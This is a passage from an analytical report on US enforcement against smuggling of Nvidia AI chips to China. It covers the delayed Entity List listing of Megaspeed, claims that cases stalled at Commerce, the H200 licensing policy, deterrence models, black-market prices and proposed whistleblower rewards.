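BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any of them had diverted chips. This standard is much lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and BIS may well have had enough evidence to meet it a year earlier. By the end of 2025, it could draw on its own inquiry and site visit, and Nvidia had initially failed to find more than a third of Megaspeed's chips.

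*Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) reports a delay of nearly a year and a half between the site visit and the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying "Commerce has the pen." President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

Bessent is only partly right about who controls the list. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies to add. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rules, but any member can propose an addition, which needs only a majority vote. If other departments wanted Megaspeed on the list, they could have tried to outvote Commerce, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

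Several explanations for the delay are possible, but the evidence for each is incomplete. The criminal inquiry could have been a reason to wait, but *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that both countries' investigations were still going on when BIS made the listing. The new charges came two weeks later.

A general freeze may explain part of the delay in listing Megaspeed, because BIS added no companies to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. If the freeze applied to Megaspeed as it did to other companies, the delay looks more like policy than a favour. But BIS was still listing other companies in September 2025, three months after its agents had visited Megaspeed.

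The worst explanation is that someone at Commerce protected Megaspeed to help Nvidia. The August email is a reason to investigate this, but no public document shows that anyone asked Commerce to leave Megaspeed off the list.

The timing suggests that publicity had an effect. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS acted two weeks after The New York Times reported on the halted inquiry, and only hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back as chief executive. New evidence could have arrived in those two weeks, but that coincidence seems unlikely.

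In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips since June 2024. They said officials reportedly knew of concerns about the company but did not move to block the chips.

A listing in the summer of 2025 would probably have stopped only a small part of these purchases, because Nvidia blocked Megaspeed that June and Super Micro says it had done so in February. The listing would have bound other sellers too, but would not by itself have exposed orders that Shao allegedly placed through other companies. BIS could have prevented far more by acting in late 2024, under the Biden administration, when it was already asking for records. But the inquiry was new, and BIS may not yet have had the evidence.

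### Did other chip cases stall?

Former officials describe a much wider problem at Commerce. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Investigators reportedly became so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

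The Commerce and Justice Departments point to their record, saying in a joint statement that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. That total matches the 16 people and the company Hao Global charged in the cases known before Shao's indictment.

The record is good evidence that the administration did not stop prosecuting chip smugglers, but it does little to rebut the former officials' complaint that agents had to go around Commerce to get cases moving. If some inquiries moved forward only because the FBI stepped in, the number of prosecutions could look adequate even while BIS was failing to do its job.

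The former officials' account has weaknesses too. They may have grievances against Lutnick, and many investigations end without charges because the evidence is thin. A second report, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), says some of the former officials also complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging". A secretary who insists on approving everything can hold up dozens of cases. Such bad management would benefit smugglers even if he didn't mean to help them or protect a particular company.

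BIS could clear up much of this by publishing how many chip inquiries it opened, closed and referred to prosecutors each year. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, 2026.

### Selling H200s while prosecuting smugglers

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, its case over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Nicholas Ganjei, the U.S. attorney in southern Texas, warned that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology". The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and that the U.S. government would take 25 percent.

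Critics argue that the president undercut the prosecutors. It is hard to convince a judge that selling a chip to a country endangers national security when the government is offering to license its sale there.

The policy change hardly affects whether the defendants are guilty. Hsu, who pleaded guilty two months before the announcement, had no licence. Exporting an H200 to China without one is still illegal, and the change does not excuse earlier exports. Prosecutors can also explain that a licence matters because it lets the government screen the customer, limit the quantity and collect the tariff, whereas a smuggler's customer could be anyone, including the Chinese military.

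The change could matter more at sentencing. Federal sentencing guidelines let judges consider how much an export violation threatened U.S. security. A defence lawyer can now argue that the threat was modest, at least for chips no more powerful than the H200. That argument would be much weaker in the Super Micro case if the servers contained newer chips that BIS still normally refuses to license.

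So far there is no clear evidence of leniency. Prosecutors charged Zheng, Liaw, Lui and others after the H200 decision, and Sun pleaded guilty ten months after it. A light sentence for Hsu would not be clear evidence either, because he agreed to cooperate.

Supporters of looser rules can argue that a narrower ban is easier to enforce. If Chinese companies can buy H200s legally, fewer of them will pay smugglers, and BIS can concentrate on the most powerful chips. The 2025 licence requirement for the H20 offers some support for this, since it gave Chinese buyers a new reason to use smugglers.

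The argument depends on buyers being able to get the chips legally. BIS has approved far more chips for China than have arrived there, and Nvidia has stopped shipping, so a Chinese company that wants thousands of H200s this month may still have to buy them from smugglers.

A 25 percent tariff adds about $70,000 to the price of a $281,000 server if the seller passes all of it on to the buyer. A smuggler who adds less than that would be cheaper than the legal seller. Some buyers would still pay more to buy legally, to get a warranty and technical support and to avoid the risk of losing their servers.

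Legal sales also make violations harder to identify. Before December 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data centre almost certainly meant that someone had broken the law. Now an investigator has to find out whether a licence covered that particular chip. Serial numbers could make this quick, but only if the exporter recorded them and BIS can look them up.

The case for a narrower ban is therefore sound in principle but largely untested. So far, the United States has faced the political drawbacks of approving the sales but has not drawn many customers away from smugglers.

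### Controls held back during trade talks

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS to avoid tough moves against China during trade talks. That month the administration also reversed its position on the H20 and said it would grant licences. Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In November, the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the trade truce, and it later froze new Entity List entries.

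These were policy choices, and in return China suspended its own new restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. An administration can reasonably decide that this is worth more than a few dozen new names on the Entity List.

The talks do not appear to have stopped criminal cases. Prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper about five weeks after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the truce, and filed the Super Micro indictment in March 2026. BIS also continued to fine American and European companies, including Applied Materials in February and Bosch in June. The slowdown was mainly in measures that name foreign companies. These measures require no arrests but are more likely to anger Beijing.

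An Entity List entry or a denial order is often the only penalty that can reach a company like Fortune Global in Hong Kong. If BIS avoids using these penalties during trade talks, the people organising the smuggling from China may face no consequences while their American partners go to prison.

The Affiliates Rule is only suspended, so compliance staff have to decide whether to spend money tracing the owners of thousands of customers for a rule that may never return. Sellers could adapt to a permanent change, but under this uncertainty, the argument that narrower rules are easier to enforce carries little weight.

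Trade talks did not block every new control. On November 19, 2026, while the truce was still in force, BIS published its rule on remote access and sales to five more countries. It listed Megaspeed four days later. Both measures hurt Chinese companies that use chips in Southeast Asia, but none of the seven companies BIS listed that week is in China.

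## Does uneven prosecution weaken deterrence?

Deterrence means preventing violations by making people expect to be caught and punished. Hsu's arrest ended his own shipments, but it deterred others only if they heard about it and decided that smuggling was too risky.

How well a punishment deters depends on how likely it is, how severe it is and how soon it follows the offence. If prosecutors charge only some of the smugglers they catch, punishment becomes less likely. If they let some off with small penalties, it also becomes less severe on average.

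The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In this model, the value of breaking the law is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Here p is the chance of punishment, Y is what the offence earns, f is the cost of the punishment in money, and U measures how much the person values a given sum. For someone who cares only about the average result, the formula simplifies to Y − pf. That person breaks the law if Y is greater than pf, so doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine.

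The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. He found little evidence that making long prison sentences even longer deters crime, and he considered the evidence on the speed of punishment ambiguous.

Most of that research covers street crime and policing, which differ greatly from server exports. It also measures the chance of getting caught, whereas uneven prosecution mostly affects what happens after someone is caught. Nagin's review is therefore a good reason to catch more smugglers, but only indirect evidence that punishing them more consistently would deter smuggling.

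Less is known about companies. *Building Better Compliance*, a Texas Law Review article, cites a review by criminologists who called corporate crime "a poorly understood problem". It also discusses a study in which Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin tracked corporate misconduct through banks' reports of suspicious transactions, consumer complaints and whistleblower reports. Since the early 2000s, U.S. agencies had brought fewer cases against companies and obtained larger fines. Lund and Sarin tentatively concluded that this approach was not deterring enough corporate crime and that larger fines alone would not solve the problem.

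### A hypothetical smuggler

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for V dollars and sells them for 20 percent more, a profit of 0.2V. If the authorities catch the smuggler, the profit is lost and there is a fine of 2V. The margin is invented, but 2V is the maximum civil fine for a large shipment. The average result is

(1 − p) × 0.2V − p × 2V = 0.2V − 2.2pV,

so smuggling pays as long as the chance of getting caught, p, is below 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 9 percent.

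If only a quarter of caught smugglers pay the fine and the rest lose just the profit, the average fine falls to 0.5V, and smuggling is profitable on average as long as p is below 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 percent. With a 20 percent chance of getting caught, someone smuggling $1 million worth of chips would on average lose $240,000 if everyone caught paid the fine, but make $60,000 if only a quarter did.

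| What happens to smugglers who get caught | Smuggling pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|
| All lose the profit and pay 2V | 9% |
| All lose the profit; a quarter also pay 2V | 29% |
| All lose the profit and pay 0.5V | 29% |
| All lose the profit; a quarter also pay 8V | 9% |
| All lose the chips before selling them; nobody pays a fine | 17% |

In this model, deterrence depends only on the average fine, so fining a quarter of smugglers 2V each deters as much as fining all of them 0.5V. Uneven prosecution weakens deterrence by lowering that average. BIS could restore the average to 2V by fining the same quarter 8V each, but the law caps civil fines at 2V. Every smuggler who is fined less than that or not at all therefore lowers the average, and BIS cannot make up the difference by fining others more.

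Seizing every detected shipment, even without any fine, would deter smugglers more than fining a quarter of them, because they would lose what they paid for the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025 across all controlled goods. But agents can only seize chips they find in time, and Epoch AI points out that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting its shipments.

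The result also depends heavily on the profit margin. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. A smuggler who doubled their money could accept up to a 33 percent chance of getting caught if everyone caught paid the fine, and up to 67 percent if only a quarter did. Shipping costs and middlemen would reduce these figures. The example leaves out prison, which may be what an individual smuggler fears most.

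### Testing the argument

The claim that uneven prosecution weakens the chip controls can be set out in five steps:

1. People who might smuggle chips notice how the government treats others.
2. The government detects only a small share of smuggling.
3. It punishes similar cases differently.
4. These differences reduce the cost that a smuggler expects.
5. The controls therefore deter less than they would if punishment were consistent.

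Smugglers seem to notice enforcement. People involved in the trade said that sellers began redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026). But a crackdown is much easier to notice than the fact that Exyte paid 18 times as much as GlobalFoundries relative to the value of the goods. Lawyers for large companies study such differences, but a broker in Shenzhen probably doesn't.

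It remains uncertain how rare detection is. Epoch AI's central estimate is 25 percent, which it considers higher than the rate for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. For example, a smuggler with a 5 percent chance of getting caught on each shipment would have about a 40 percent chance of getting caught at least once in ten shipments.

If the chance of getting caught were 25 percent, consistent enforcement would matter a great deal to the hypothetical smuggler. He would expect to lose money if everyone caught paid the fine, because the break-even point would be 9 percent, but to profit if only a quarter paid, because it would rise to 29 percent. But Epoch's figure includes smuggling that journalists exposed and nobody punished, so the chance of punishment is lower.

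The evidence that similar cases are treated differently is mixed. The clearest unexplained difference in treatment, between Exyte and GlobalFoundries, did not involve AI chips. Only three people have pleaded guilty to smuggling AI chips, too few to establish a sentencing pattern. A would-be smuggler is more likely to notice that some participants, such as Fortune Global in Hong Kong, have faced no announced penalty.

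The weakest step is the claim that differences between cases reduce the expected cost. They do if some offenders simply receive lighter penalties, but leniency can also help the government catch more people. Suppose the hypothetical smuggler has an 8 percent chance of getting caught and everyone who gets caught pays 2V, so smuggling is barely profitable. The government then waives the fine for one smuggler in four in return for information, and the chance of getting caught rises to 15 percent. Smuggling now breaks even at a 0.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 12 percent, chance of getting caught, so it is no longer profitable even though punishment is less even.

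Leniency toward Hsu, who cooperated, and Bosch, which disclosed its own violations, gives the government something in return. The argument that uneven prosecution weakens deterrence is much stronger when offenders escape punishment for reasons that do not help enforcement, such as political connections, delays or a lack of agents.

### Could unpredictable penalties deter more?

Risk-averse people would rather pay a certain $500,000 than face a one-in-four chance of paying $2 million, although the average cost is the same. If smugglers are risk-averse, random penalties should deter them more than uniform penalties with the same average. In *Criminal Law and Behavioral Law and Economics* (1999), the legal scholar Alon Harel and the economist Uzi Segal made a related argument that uncertainty can deter crime, particularly uncertainty about the chance of getting caught.

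This objection is serious, but Becker's model gives a reason to doubt that it applies to criminals. He pointed out that if offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, the model implies that they like risk. Such people would be drawn to odds that let most of those caught go unpunished. So the evidence that certainty of punishment matters more than severity counts against the idea that random penalties frighten smugglers. A large company with a cautious legal department may well respond differently.

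The objection also holds only if penalties are random. Suppose there are 100 potential smugglers, each with a 20 percent chance of getting caught, and half of those caught pay 2V. If nobody can tell in advance who will pay, each smuggler can expect to lose 0.04V, so none should smuggle. If everyone knows which 50 would never pay, those 50 can each expect to make 0.16V and will smuggle. The other 50 can each expect to lose 0.24V, so they will stay out or hire one of the first 50 to smuggle for them.

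Enforcement in the chip cases varies most clearly by location. Organisers in Hong Kong or mainland China are much less likely to be punished than their partners in Texas.

A pattern of favouritism would be worse, because it would reward companies for seeking influence as well as for avoiding detection. The delay in listing Megaspeed raised suspicions of favouritism, but there is no public proof of it. Suspicion alone could do some damage. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a paper about regulating technology companies in general, notes that agencies usually keep decisions not to pursue a case confidential. It accepts that there are good reasons for this, but argues that confidentiality lets an agency drop strong cases without anyone questioning the decision. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a company escaped because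 investigators were unlucky, the evidence was weak or the company had political help, and they may assume favouritism.

### American sellers

Sellers such as Super Micro and Lenovo have assets in the United States and a business to protect, so penalties can reach them. *Building Better Compliance* quotes a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, an American businessman who later ran federal price controls: 20 percent of companies will always obey a regulation, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the other 75 percent will obey as long as they think the 5 percent will get caught. The percentages aren't based on research, but the idea suggests why uneven enforcement could matter beyond the smugglers. An honest seller that turns away a suspicious $100 million order may become less careful if a competitor takes the order and goes unpunished.

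Rare punishment may weaken deterrence among sellers more than uneven punishment does. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS has been reluctant to penalise companies without evidence that they knew about a violation, even though the law allows it. If BIS almost never punishes weak checks, its enforcement is consistent but gives sellers little reason to improve.

Cohen and colleagues argue that technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business and that agencies rarely charge the individuals responsible. In the chip cases, by contrast, prosecutors have charged 17 individuals and only one company. This should worry executives who are tempted to take part in a scheme, but it does less to deter a company whose staff merely fail to ask questions.

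Some evidence suggests that sellers change their behaviour under pressure. Bosch hired 66 more compliance employees while its case was open, and Super Micro reorganised its compliance department after the March 2026 indictment. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported Nvidia's changes on November 30, the day before Huang testified to the House. Each company was responding to its own trouble. Deterrence also requires companies to change because of what happened to others, and these examples do not show whether Applied Materials' $252 million penalty had that effect on chip sellers.

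Even if a company really expands its compliance department, that is only a first step. A better measure than the size of the department would be how many suspicious orders the company refuses, or how many servers it cannot find when it checks on customers.

### Brokers

Brokers arrange purchases, shell companies and shipping, and often own little that the government can take. If a broker's company has only 0.3V to lose, a fine of 2V is no worse than a fine of 0.3V. The hypothetical smuggler's break-even point then rises from 9 percent to 40 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.5), however consistently BIS imposes the maximum fine. Punishing the company achieves little, because a broker can replace it online for a few thousand dollars, according to Grunewald and Fist.

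Prison is therefore the main threat to brokers, but only where American authorities can arrest them. BIS investigations led to 2,668 months of prison sentences in fiscal 2025, an average of about 41 months for each of the 65 people and companies convicted. However, that total includes a 192-month sentence in a cocaine trafficking case and no sentences for AI chips. The sentences for Hsu and Sun should be a much better guide to what other brokers risk.

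Delays in bringing charges may weaken this threat further. Smuggled chips took weeks rather than months to arrive in 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist. Charges in the known cases came between 6 and 34 months after the alleged conduct began. Research has not established how much the delay itself reduces deterrence, but a broker who is not deterred can complete many deals before being charged.

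### Buyers in China

A company in Shenzhen that buys smuggled servers usually has nothing to fear from an American court. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the computer hardware publication GamersNexus spoke with middlemen, users and repair shops about the trade, and concluded that in China it is "just a market". In *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, Stan (2026) reports that a vendor in Shenzhen told another newspaper he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

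More consistent sentences in Texas or New York would not deter these buyers directly, but could still affect them by leading smugglers to charge more or refuse orders. An Entity List entry would add little deterrence unless the buyer also wanted other American goods.

### Prices and availability in China

BIS says it is "restoring the power of deterrence" and cites its higher penalties and larger number of indictments. *Building Better Compliance* calls relying on such figures alone "bean counting". An agency might bring more cases because it is catching a larger share of smugglers or because more people are smuggling, and it might bring no cases whether everyone complies or no one does.

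Black-market prices are better evidence. If smugglers become more afraid, some should stop and the rest should demand more money, so prices in China should rise relative to prices elsewhere.

| Date | Prices and availability in China | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States | No convictions for smuggling AI chips |
| About December 2025 | A server with Nvidia B300 chips costs 4 million yuan | Justice Department announces Operation Gatekeeper |
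| June 2026 | The same kind of server costs more than twice as much; A100 servers have tripled to as much as $82,000 | Super Micro indictment; a customs freeze |
| November 2026 | B300 servers cost up to $3.4 million, five to six times the U.S. price | New rule on remote access and five more countries |

Chinese chip dealers gave the price of 4 million yuan in interviews with the Financial Times, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). That is roughly $570,000 at about seven yuan to the dollar. The November figures in Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) imply a U.S. price of $570,000 to $680,000. If the U.S. price had not changed much, smuggled B300 servers cost about the same in China as in the United States at the end of 2025, and several times as much a year later.

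Global demand for AI chips cannot easily explain this, because it would have raised prices in both countries. Something made it much harder or riskier to get the chips into China, but there are several possible causes. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links the June increase to both the customs freeze and the crackdown. Demand may also have grown faster in China than elsewhere. The true increase is probably smaller than the sixfold rise between the two figures, because $3.4 million was the highest price on offer, while the earlier figure was closer to an ordinary price.

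The prices are also too far apart in time to isolate the effect of any one prosecution. That would require comparing weekly prices before and after an indictment with prices outside China over the same period. In April 2026, Epoch AI suggested only that disrupting several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow of chips.

Ferreira writes that buyers can find restricted Nvidia chips in Shenzhen by asking the right person, and attributes this partly to uneven enforcement. This open trade is evidence that the controls have not deterred everyone. But a buyer who has to pay five times the American price can afford far fewer chips, and the high price suggests that the controls, or other barriers, have stopped many people.

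High prices also attract new smugglers. Someone who buys a server at the U.S. price and sells it for five times as much earns a profit of 4V before expenses and, in the earlier example, could accept a 67 percent chance of paying a 2V fine. Enforcement that deters most smugglers may therefore leave the trade to a few who earn very large profits, unless the chance of punishment keeps rising with the price.

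Stan reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale within a week of the November 2026 rule, and that a seller called GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule. Owners of data centres abroad may have expected to lose their Chinese customers and decided to sell. GPU Mart has an interest in attracting buyers, which makes its account less reliable. If it is right, the rule change put more chips on the market in a week than any known prosecution has.

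The shift to Europe is the closest thing to direct evidence that uneven enforcement itself matters. Smugglers began buying chips there and sending them through Hong Kong, presumably because they expected fewer questions than in Southeast Asia. None of the five countries in BIS's November rule is in Europe. The pressure on Southeast Asia may still have raised smugglers' costs by pushing them onto longer routes. But if enforcement is strict in one region and lax in another, at least some smugglers will move rather than stop.

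### Would whistleblower rewards help?

A smuggler needs helpers, and any of them could report the scheme. Tips have already helped investigators in the English case, the Houston cases and Singapore's inquiry into server sales.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would encourage more tips by paying people who report export violations and protecting them from retaliation. BIS would run the reward programme. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate unanimously, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

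The bill then went to the House, where a committee had reported out a companion version in April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). There is no sign that the full House has voted on it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the December defence bill, none of which is a whistleblower reward programme. But the defence bill is more than 4,000 pages long, so it could still contain one.

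Grunewald and Fist recommend copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. They estimate that its programme has helped collect $7 billion to $22 billion since 2011. A similar programme for export controls would give a warehouse worker who noticed colleagues moving serial numbers onto replica servers a strong reason to report it to BIS. At the SEC's rates, someone who exposed a violation like Applied Materials' could receive $25 million to $76 million.

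Suppose 20 people know about a scheme, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

If rewards raise each person's chance of reporting to 3 percent, the chance that at least one person reports rises to about 46 percent. That would make smuggling unprofitable for the hypothetical smuggler with a 20 percent margin, even if only a quarter of those caught pay the fine. The example is invented and works only if BIS acts on every tip, but it shows how rewards could make up for uneven penalties by making smugglers more likely to be caught. Large schemes would be the most vulnerable because they need the most helpers.

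BIS may not have enough agents to follow up on tips. In the English case, charges came about two years after the tip. Grunewald and Fist note that BIS spent only $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, less than the estimated profits from three smuggling cases reported that year. Rewards would also attract mistaken and dishonest tips, which agents would have to sort through. If former officials are right that cases stalled inside the Commerce Department in 2025, more tips would not have fixed that.

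Rewards also depend on someone paying a penalty. An employee who reports Super Micro or Lenovo could expect the company to have enough money to pay one, but an employee who reports a shell company in Malaysia might get nothing. BIS could pay small fixed rewards for tips that lead to a seizure or an arrest, even when it collects no fine.

Grunewald and Fist also suggest letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they can when a company defrauds the government. This would address uneven enforcement more directly, because a case could go ahead even if BIS chose not to pursue it. Courts would need to keep these lawsuits secret at first to avoid warning suspects in a criminal investigation. Private citizens would mostly sue American companies that could afford to pay, so the lawsuits would do little to deter a broker in Hong Kong.
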